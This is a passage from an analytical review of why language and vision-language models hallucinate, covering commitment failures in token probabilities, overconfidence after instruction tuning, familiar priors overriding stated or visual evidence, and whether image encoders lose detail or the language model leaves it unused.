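The three correct forms add up to 0.490. The paper gives a total of 0.501, and less likely forms presumably contribute the rest. Together, the correct forms are clearly more probable than "Mos", but greedy decoding compares single tokens and picks "Mos". The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the selection margin for "Saint" is ln(0.244/0.312), or about −0.25. If the correct forms counted as one token, the margin would be ln(0.501/0.312), or about +0.47.

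Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the correct answer's P_mass is at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families on 3,000 short questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 41–47% in the largest. They also made up a larger share of all questions in the larger models, as shown in the last column below, which is calculated from the paper's counts.

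| Instruction-tuned model | Commitment failures, share of errors | With a wrong first token, share of errors | Commitment failures, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 6.0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 8.8% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% | 26% |

The paper concludes that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the rate also rose with model size at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4.

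#### Right first token, wrong answer

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's answer began with an acceptable token and then went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was Adam Smith, but the model answered with the singer Adam Levine. The probability of the first token, "Adam", counts toward Adam Smith, but it would be just as high if all of it came from Adam Levine. First-token mass can't distinguish the two, so it may greatly overstate how often the model had the right answer. Titles and common words such as "Sir", "Saint" and "The" cause the same problem because they begin so many names. Even in the cathedral example, "Saint" and "C" could begin the names of other churches.

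Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also checked the second token. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77–83% of the answers that went wrong after an acceptable first token still matched an accepted name at the second. The models also gave that second token a probability close to 1. But two tokens may not identify an answer either, as in the paper's example of George Washington and George Washington Carver. Because the scoring relies on matching text, some of these answers could also be correct but written in a form missing from the list of accepted names.

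The remaining commitment failures, in which the first token was wrong, fit the name better. They made up 3–10% of all errors in the instruction-tuned models. That share still tends to rise with model size, but it is far below the 16–47% in the paper's headline finding.

#### How often splitting changes the answer

Splitting probability among several correct forms can cause an error only if those forms together have more probability than the winning token. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a similar condition for multiple choice. If the total probability of strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition among surface forms can't change the prediction.

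By this standard, Saint Basil's Cathedral is an unusual case. Yeom and colleagues divided the winning token's probability by the total probability of all forms of the correct answer. Among failures with a wrong first token, the median ratio was above 1 in every instruction-tuned model and reached 1.65 in Qwen2.5-72B. The wrong token alone was therefore more probable than all the correct forms combined in more than half of these cases.

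The researchers also grouped tokens with the same meaning before choosing the most probable answer. This repaired 5.7% of first-token failures in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 6.7% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. In the instruction-tuned versions it repaired 2.4% and 1.8%, or about four and two questions out of 3,000. Splitting probability among tokens with the same meaning therefore causes some errors, but very few in the larger models people are likely to use.

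### A slip or an uncertain guess

Yeom and colleagues' main comparison seems to show that the model had the correct answer but spread its probability too thinly across different forms. In Qwen3.5-9B, they compared 128 failures with a wrong first token to 840 correct responses. The correct answer's total probability was at least 0.2 in both groups, but its most probable form averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct responses.

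An appendix to the paper reports that the correct answer's total probability was about 0.26 when the model failed and 0.79 when it answered correctly. In both cases almost all of that probability was on one form of the answer, so in the failures the right answer had much less probability overall, rather than being split across its forms. The wrong token that won had an average probability of 0.44. These failures look like uncertainty between two answers, with the wrong one favoured.

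A reasonable guess under uncertainty can meet the definition of a commitment failure. Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions, and on each it gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Its best choice is always the more probable answer, but choosing it still gets about 40 questions wrong. In all 40, the right answer had a probability of 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the commitment-failure rate would be 100%.

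This could also explain part of the rise in the commitment-failure rate with model size. A small model with little information about a question may spread its probability over many answers, leaving the right one below 0.2. A larger model may concentrate its probability on two or three answers and then output the wrong one. It would have more information than the small model and a higher commitment-failure rate, even if it never misfired.

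There is good evidence that such probabilities reflect real uncertainty in base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. It then compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that answer was right. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

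Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles that of Kalai and colleagues, who argue that pretraining tends to correct poor calibration because poor calibration makes predictions worse. For whole answers, the explanation also requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. If a calibrated base model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer and 0.5 to a wrong one, it is uncertain, and choosing the wrong answer is a reasonable bet.

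*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options when the same question is asked as multiple choice, and a gap otherwise. In a ranking of candidate answers computed from hidden states, the correct answer had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 in gaps.

The output probabilities separated near misses from gaps about equally well. If we pick one error of each kind at random, the correct answer ranks higher in the near miss roughly 80% of the time. The model's confidence in its own reply didn't separate them, so a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't use it to find the near misses. The results support the idea that the correct answer is often a runner-up, but we would also expect this from a model that is unsure. Seeing the right option might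 settle the doubt, as it could with reversed questions.

Yeom and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much mass the correct answer has when a model answers wrongly. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer in complete sentences and measured P_mass at the point where it named the answer. According to the main text, the correct answer's mass averaged 0.77 even when the model got the question wrong, which would be hard to attribute to uncertainty. But an appendix says that wrong answers in the same kind of test had almost no mass on the correct answer at any point. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 0.77 figure is poor evidence that the model had the answer.

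### Instruction tuning and confident errors

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend with model size to instruction tuning, which they say concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Their clearest evidence comes from failures in which the first token was wrong. The probability of that token rose with size in instruction-tuned models but stayed around 0.3 in base models.

| Model | Wrong token's probability, tuned | Wrong token's probability, base | Commitment failures, tuned | Commitment failures, base |
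|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.33 | 0.26 | 16% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 47% | 40% |

Other research also suggests that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) systematically breaks the calibration of base models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and found that the tuned versions were overconfident whatever data they were tuned on.

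Sharpening can't explain why the wrong token ranks first, though. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second. Doubling both logits makes it about 7.4 times as probable, but the order stays the same. A model sharpened in this way gives the same answers with more confidence. To create a new error, tuning would have to change which token ranks first, and Yeom and colleagues don't show that it changes the ranking for the worse. The tuned versions of the two largest models answered more questions correctly than the base versions, with the share rising from 37.5% to 44.7% for Llama and from 34.3% to 36.4% for Qwen.

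The last two columns of the table point the same way. Large base models have commitment failures at rates similar to those of tuned models, so instruction tuning isn't necessary for them. The comparison also depends on the threshold. If a commitment failure requires a mass of at least 0.4, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B is 37% with tuning and 20% without it. At 0.1, the base version has the slightly higher rate. (Three of the small Qwen base models had rates of 2% or less, but they usually began with a line break, so their first token reveals little about the answer.)

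Instruction tuning makes the remaining errors harder to notice. If a base model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.3, sampling again will often produce a different answer. A tuned model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.57 will repeat it more often, and the higher probability can be mistaken for knowledge. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ, which would catch fewer of the tuned model's errors.

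It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. Ruscio and Thompson tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters. Yeom and colleagues' two largest models date from 2024. One of them belongs to an older Qwen generation, so the trend with size in that family is partly a comparison between generations. Both studies also had models answer immediately, and thinking first may change a model's leading answer and its confidence. Outside researchers can't repeat the measurements on most commercial models because developers don't release the hidden states or the full set of probabilities for the first token.

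## Familiar associations that override the evidence

A model can also give a wrong answer because it is the usual one. Ruscio and Thompson found that common words have a small advantage whatever the question, but a prior can be much more specific. A model that has learned from many texts and pictures that the Adidas logo has three stripes may answer "three" about a picture that shows four. On this account, the model has the evidence for the right answer in its weights, the prompt or an image, but a more familiar association outweighs it.

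### Weighing a prior against the evidence

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes many hallucinations to such a competition. One of its questions asks the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both men fit the question's description of a prominent theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society. But the question adds that this scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which leaves only Witten.

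Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, shows how the familiar answer can still win:

P(familiar | evidence) / P(correct | evidence) = [P(familiar) / P(correct)] × [P(evidence | familiar) / P(evidence | correct)]

Suppose training makes Einstein 20 times as likely as Witten, and the model treats the remark about the prize as favouring Witten by a factor of 5. Einstein is still 4 times as likely. A model that fully used the remark would treat it as almost conclusive evidence against Einstein, because he did win the prize. The error could therefore come from too strong a prior or from giving the evidence too little weight, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

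Hu and colleagues prove a theorem in which a model gives the familiar answer if its association is frequent enough in the training data. The main version assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so frequency largely decides between them. In a looser version, the prompt can shift the odds by a limited factor, and the model still gives the familiar answer if that answer's advantage exceeds the factor. Nobody has measured these quantities in a commercial model, so the case for the theory depends on experiments.

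### Facts that models know but don't apply

To create tempting wrong answers, Hu and colleagues took profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and kept the most similar pairs. Gemini wrote a description compatible with both scientists in each pair, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. In separate conversations, the researchers asked about the deciding fact for each candidate, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did.

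| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Both facts right | Wrong choices when both facts were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
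| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

Depending on the model and setting, 36–80% of the wrong choices concerned pairs for which the model had answered both factual questions correctly. (Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have helped it answer them.)

Lucky guesses on the factual questions explain few of these cases. The right answer is always "yes" for one scientist and "no" for the other. A model that guessed both answers independently, with the same tendency to say "yes", would get both right as often as it got both wrong. GPT-5.2 with low thinking got both wrong on only 29 questions, so it probably got both right by luck on about 29 others. If it also guessed on the main question, it would get about half of those wrong, or roughly 15 of its 198 wrong choices in this group.

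Although the models evidently had the facts, their errors don't show that a familiar association overrode them. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The association therefore rarely overrode the deciding fact when that fact was in the prompt. Without the profiles, the model had to recall the fact while answering a different question, and more thinking greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek. Both results would also fit the failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues describe.

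The results on fame also conflict with a simple frequency account. The researchers scored each scientist's fame from the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than from famous names. That is plausible, but they couldn't check how often those associations occur in the models' training data.

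### Evidence stated in the prompt

A better test of the theory puts the deciding evidence in the prompt. Hu and colleagues report that when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking. The short distance suggests that answer, but washing the car requires driving it there.

The researchers built 500 two-option questions of this kind from a database of words that people associate with one another. Gemini chose the wrong action in 3.6% of them, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning in 36.4%. The questions require no obscure facts, so failed recall is a less likely explanation for the errors. But some of the expected answers depend on workplace conventions. In one question, the right way to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable during a live show is over the headset rather than in person. A model could get such a question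 wrong without being misled by a strong association.

Documents can also contradict what a model has learned. The low error rates with the scientists' profiles don't show what happens then, because those profiles were accurate. *CoRect*, which studied such conflicts, found that the correct token often ranked first at some layer and then lost to another token. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McKenna and colleagues, which found that models judging whether one statement follows from another may rely on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data instead of on the premise they were given.

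A model is sometimes right to ignore a document. If a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, "Paris" is still the better answer for a user who just wants to know where they were held. A high rate of answers from memory is therefore evidence of hallucination only if the instructions made clear that the model should answer from the document.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

Pictures offer a clearer test, because someone who asks how many legs the animal in a photograph has is plainly asking about the photograph. Vo and colleagues made small changes to familiar images and showed them to five commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They asked the models to count the changed element or, for optical illusions, to answer a yes-or-no question. On a sample of unaltered images, the models identified every subject and gave every count correctly.

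| Pictures | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | An extra leg | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Chess starting positions | A piece removed or replaced | 26% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |
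| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the textbook answer is wrong | 51% |

The published average accuracy is 17.05%, but it falls to about 11% without the illusions, half of which a model would get right by always giving the textbook answer. Across all seven kinds of picture, 75.7% of answers matched the usual one, such as three stripes for Adidas.

Poor counting alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers, so the fact that wrong answers cluster on one number is good evidence of a prior. Two further experiments changed the strength of the association while leaving the counted object the same or nearly the same. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" beside a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of answers giving the usual number from 76% to 35%. Accuracy rose by only about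 half as much as that share fell, so many of the usual answers must have been replaced by other wrong ones, which shows that the models were poor at counting as well as biased.

The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models couldn't have learned how they should look. Even so, 56% of the wrong counts followed the pattern in the surrounding cells. A misleading expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

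These scores are out of date for the best models. Vo and colleagues found similar bias in GPT-5 and Grok 4, but the models Alzahrani and colleagues tested in 2026 got about half of that study's edited pictures right.

### Captions that suggest the wrong word

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a sentence can mislead a model about a picture. In their main example, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The model must complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The words alone suggest "volleyball", which is also in the picture but isn't what the women are playing.

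They measured how strongly the words favoured the wrong answer by giving the model the caption without the picture:

p_ling = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

If the caption alone gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.006, p_ling is 0.99. To find out where the process failed, the researchers also asked separately whether anyone in the picture was playing soccer, who was playing which sport, and whether a false pairing, such as women playing volleyball, was true.

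The researchers compared captions where the model kept its wrong text-only answer with captions where the picture corrected it. The largest difference was in rejecting false pairings. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, rejected them for 16.1% of the captions where it stayed wrong and 59.8% of those where it corrected its answer. Where it stayed wrong, it also confirmed the true pairings 87.5% of the time. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would produce similar results, so confirming that the women are playing soccer is weak evidence that the model saw this in the picture.

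The most informative cases are therefore the ones where a model answered every question about the picture correctly, including those whose answer was "no". In these cases, the five models completed 90–96% of captions correctly even when p_ling was at least 0.99. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points higher when p_ling was lower, but the groups were small. The 7.8-point difference compares one error in 43 captions with ten in 99. Strong priors may sometimes override evidence that a model has taken in, but they seldom did in this experiment.

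Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior while keeping the same details of the picture. In a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom, for example, they changed "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". Some of these changes altered the model's answer. The researchers selected these examples to show that the effect can occur, so the examples don't show how common it is.

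### Pictures that override stored knowledge

A picture can also override a very strong association. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, gave models the words "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B assigned "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 12B assigned it almost 100%. With the picture, "sun" became more probable than "moon" in both models, and Gemma's probability for "moon" fell to 0.02%.

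The researchers tested each model on more than 430 such pictures, after removing those for which the unusual answer was already more likely than the usual one without the picture. LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word to the one that fitted the picture in only 27% of cases. The paper reports 24% for Gemma 3 in one place and 18% in another.

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the contributions of individual components to locate the competition inside the models. Attention mostly favoured the word that fitted the picture, while the MLPs mostly favoured the usual word, and both tendencies were strongest in the upper layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which MLPs supply the stored associations. The 20 attention heads that most favoured the picture directed about 60% of their attention to it, compared with about 28% for the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge.

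The researchers reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the other group's attention to the text. This raised the share of usual answers from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma 3. The opposite change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%, and changing 100 random heads in the same way had little effect. Weakening the picture's influence would be expected to favour the prior, so the main finding is that so few heads carry that influence. Adjusting them could also make the same model rely more on the picture or more on its memory.

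### What decides which side wins

The strength of the prior can't be the whole answer, because "moon" was almost certain in Gemma 3 and still lost. The kind of evidence probably matters more. The oddities in Ortu and colleagues' pictures are mostly whole objects or obvious features, such as a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat or oranges on an operating table. Vo and colleagues changed a count by one and left the rest of the subject as it was. In terms of Bayes' rule, a large sun in the sky strongly favours "sun" over "moon", whereas a fifth leg may be only slightly more compatible with "five" than with "four" after the model has processed the picture. (Whether the image encoder loses such details or the language model ignores them is a separate dispute.)

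Results from models trained specifically to count support this explanation. Vo and colleagues found that two such models, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the altered pictures and gave the usual answer less than half as often as the five commercial models. The counting models presumably store the number of stripes in the Adidas logo as well as any other model does, but get more evidence from the image. However, their training may also differ from that of the commercial models in other relevant ways.

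Fang and colleagues found that all five of their models were less accurate when the text-only prior was stronger. Four were also more accurate when the caption mentioned more of the visual details relevant to the missing word, perhaps because those details helped the model find the right part of the picture.

The effect of model size is unclear. Fang and colleagues conclude that larger models can often use a picture to overcome a misleading caption. But Vo and colleagues found that larger models in the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. A larger model may extract more information from a picture but also have stronger learned associations, so the result could depend on which increases faster for a given task.

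### Right answers without the relevant detail

A model can also answer correctly from prior knowledge, and an ordinary test can't distinguish these answers from ones based on the image. A model could score 100% on Vo and colleagues' unaltered animal images by recognising each animal and giving its usual number of legs, without counting them.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured how much of the picture models need on POPE, a test that asks whether a particular object is in an image. With no image, seven models scored 50–57%, roughly the level of guessing, so they couldn't answer from the question alone. But models apparently don't need much of the picture, since randomly discarding 75% of the visual tokens lowered the scores of two of the tested models by only about 3 points.

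The researchers then covered only the object in question with a black box, and the models still said it was there in 44–84% of cases. That answer may be correct, since a baseball player probably does have a glove behind the box. Replacing the object with something unrelated is a better test, because the right answer is then "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of those cases, evidently because the rest of the scene was enough to suggest the missing object.

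Accuracy also conceals changes in the model's probabilities. Lan and colleagues calculated

Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Hiding or replacing the object lowered Δ, often without making it negative. In those cases, the model had therefore detected that something was missing but still gave the same answer. A test that records only whether answers are right or wrong would not show this effect.

This insensitivity weakens one of Ortu and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that the picture-favouring heads deal specifically with conflicts, because suppressing those heads' attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged. But if a model can lose three-quarters of its visual tokens and score nearly as well on POPE, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether those heads matter for ordinary vision.

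### When following the prior is reasonable

If the evidence is unclear, the usual answer may be the best one. Suppose that one chicken in 10,000 photographs has three legs, and that a model misreads the number of legs 5% of the time, seeing three when there are two or two when there are three. If it sees three, the chance that the chicken really has three is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2%

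Answering "two" would be right 99.8% of the time. "Three" would be the better answer only if the model misread fewer than about one picture in 10,000. Vo and colleagues' probe recovered the leg count from image encoders with 95% accuracy, far short of that standard. A model could therefore receive a fairly good signal of the extra leg and still be right to disregard it on ordinary photographs.

Fang and colleagues point out that the priors misleading a model also carry much of its general knowledge, so suppressing them could make other answers worse. This is a risk for methods such as contrastive decoding, which penalises answers the model would favour without a clear view of the image.

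The objection explains why a model might develop strong priors, but it doesn't excuse all these errors. People also expect chickens to have two legs, yet they counted correctly in nearly all of Alzahrani and colleagues' edited pictures, so the evidence was clear enough. The car-wash question contains no unclear evidence. A reasonable guesser with too little evidence should often say so when given the chance. But when Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of each image and offered "unknown" as an answer, no model chose it more than 9% of the time.

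Vo and colleagues showed models examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, before asking about another picture. A reasonable guesser would then have considered an extra leg far more likely than in an ordinary photograph, but the models' accuracy didn't improve, and some thinking models questioned whether the examples were valid. Telling the models to rely on the image alone helped only slightly.

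## Whether visual detail is lost or ignored

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged puma, its image encoder may have discarded the extra leg, or the encoder may have passed on that detail and the language model didn't use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but a better encoder would help only if the encoder had lost the detail.

### Pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that many visual errors begin in the image encoder. Most open vision-language models at the time used CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures. The training moves each picture's vector toward the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. A caption such as "a dog on the grass" fits the picture whichever way the dog faces, so the training may do little to make CLIP preserve the direction.

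To find details that CLIP loses, the researchers compared it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text. They searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically and DINOv2 encoded differently. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A pair is "CLIP-blind" if its similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers looked for the visible difference in each of 150 such pairs and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the guessing rate, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind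 people. (These are models from 2023, so the scores say little about current ones.)

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, viewpoint, position and number. They tested ten CLIP-type encoders without a language model by having them match pairs of pictures to short descriptions. The best encoder matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly, and one with 5 billion parameters matched 33.3%. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

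That correlation rests on only nine points, so if the measured value is 0.7, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some differences may also be hard for any system. Nearly equal vectors are weaker evidence of loss than they seem. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, and a language model could learn to use a difference of that size if it were consistent. CLIP's similarity score also compares one vector for each whole picture, while LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch. The patch vectors may preserve details that the summary vector loses.

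An experiment that changed the encoder's output is more convincing. Tong and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA on a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. These models did better on the questions about CLIP-blind pairs, but they got worse at following instructions as the share of DINOv2 rose. The language model could evidently use some visual detail that CLIP alone hadn't supplied in a usable form.

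Later work also found weaknesses in encoders. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained several CLIP-type encoders and raised their average scores on the matching test, so the original training must have been part of the problem. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested encoders on saliency, the simple visual features that make part of a picture stand out. All of them beat chance, but their scores were low, and the paper concludes that encoders sometimes fail to supply the information this task needs. It contrasts these scores with language models' good scores on a 50-question quiz about the psychology of visual attention. That comparison isn't very informative, because a language model can answer questions about the theory and still be unable to apply it to visual tokens.

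### Comparing a model with its own encoder

If the encoder is the main problem, a vision-language model should do about as well as its encoder allows. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) that models did far worse. They tested four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, on six visual tasks. They then gave the same tasks to vision-language models that connected each encoder, with its weights unchanged, to the language model Vicuna.

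In three of the tasks, the model must match a point marked in one picture to one of four points marked in another. To read the answer from the encoder, the researchers took its vector for the patch at the first point and chose the candidate point whose patch had the most similar vector. They used similar comparisons for art style and for finding the picture that shows a different object. Only the depth task, which involves judging which of two objects is closer to the camera, required training an extra network on top of the encoder.

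The table gives averages over the four encoders, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of similar objects | 43% | 28% | 31% | 25% |
| Match the same point in a changed view or light | 68% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 33% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| Choose the closer object | 86% | 64% | 61% | 50% |
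| Match the art style | 73% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Find the different object | 54% | 32% | 31% | 25–33% |

On most tasks, the whole model did no better with the pictures than with a blank image. The detail wasn't lost in the connector either. Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder's test for four tasks on the visual tokens after the connector and at each layer of the language model, and accuracy mostly held up, at least until the last layer. A better encoder didn't help. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best on any.

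The comparison favors the encoders because the researchers gave the encoder test the positions of the marked points. The whole model had to find the dots, read their letters, compare the right patches across two pictures and reply with a letter. It could have failed at any of the other steps even if it compared the patches correctly. On matching by function, the encoders also gave the model little information to use. They averaged only 33%, and one of them, SigLIP, scored no better than guessing.

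The language model may also never have learned to use the information. In the main experiment, training on pictures changed only the connector and not Vicuna, so the visual tokens may have held the information in a form Vicuna couldn't use. Fu and colleagues partly address this by testing InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, and they found similar gaps. They also fine-tuned each part of their own models separately, and on most tasks tuning the language model helped more than tuning the encoder or the connector. The language model may therefore often ignore a detail because training never taught it to use that detail.

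*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models tend to ignore details that have no name. Models were much better at matching things that have names than things that don't, although probes found enough information to match both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. A model may convert what is in the picture into words and compare the words, so it would have little to compare when a detail has no word.

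Other research suggests that the language model does some of the visual processing itself. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, at their best, the visual representations inside a language model supported matching tasks better than those it had received, so its layers continue to process the picture. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual tokens of three CLIP-based models by limiting how the tokens exchanged information with one another. The language models largely compensated on a task about the content of the picture, so a language model may still be able to recover a detail that is faint in the encoder's output.

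### Attention on the right region during wrong answers

The evidence in *Hidden in plain sight* that models overlook detail comes from outside the answering process, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured attention while models were answering. For each question, people had drawn a box around the part of the picture that contains the answer. In the early layers, attention went mostly to the words of the question. In the deeper layers, more of it went to the picture, concentrated on a few small regions. Patches inside the box received much more attention than other patches in these deeper layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

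The researchers used this pattern to help the model. They first took about 100 examples with boxes and measured how well the attention in each layer separated the patches inside the box from the rest, then kept the best 10% of layers. For a new question, they averaged the attention that these layers gave to each patch. If a patch scored more than ten times as high as every neighbour, they treated it as noise and replaced its score with the neighbours' average. After blurring the scores to avoid hard edges, they darkened the picture wherever the score was low:

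new pixel value = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel value

Here e is the smoothed score, from 0 to 1. A region with no attention loses half its brightness, while a region with the highest score keeps its original brightness. The model then answers the question from the altered picture.

| Model | Whose attention chose the region | Exact answers before | Exact answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own | 73.4% | 78.4% |
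| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Its own | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Its own | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL's | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL's | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL's | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL's | 79.3% | 82.9% |

Highlighting improved every model, while just telling the models to attend to the visual evidence had almost no effect on these scores. The largest gain was 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it isn't evidence that this model had found the right region. The researchers couldn't extract attention from the LLaVA and InternVL models for technical reasons, so for those models they highlighted the regions that Qwen2.5-VL had found. In the four models that used their own attention, highlighting removed a net 11–21% of the errors.

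Attention to a region also doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly. An attention weight measures how strongly one position draws on another, regardless of what information that other position contains. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread an 8 as a 3 because the encoder blurred the digit. All four tests in the table involve reading text in documents, receipts, infographics or photographs, where such errors are likely.

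The gains don't show whether the detail was lost or ignored, because darkening the picture changes the encoder's input. With less clutter, the encoder may produce clearer vectors for the remaining text, which would be an improvement in perception. To test whether the language model had failed to use good information, the experiment would have to keep the encoder's output fixed and change only the steps after it.

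### Estimating how many errors come from unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Encoded but Unused* and estimated how often evidence goes unused. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to test whether the right answer could be decoded from the visual tokens.

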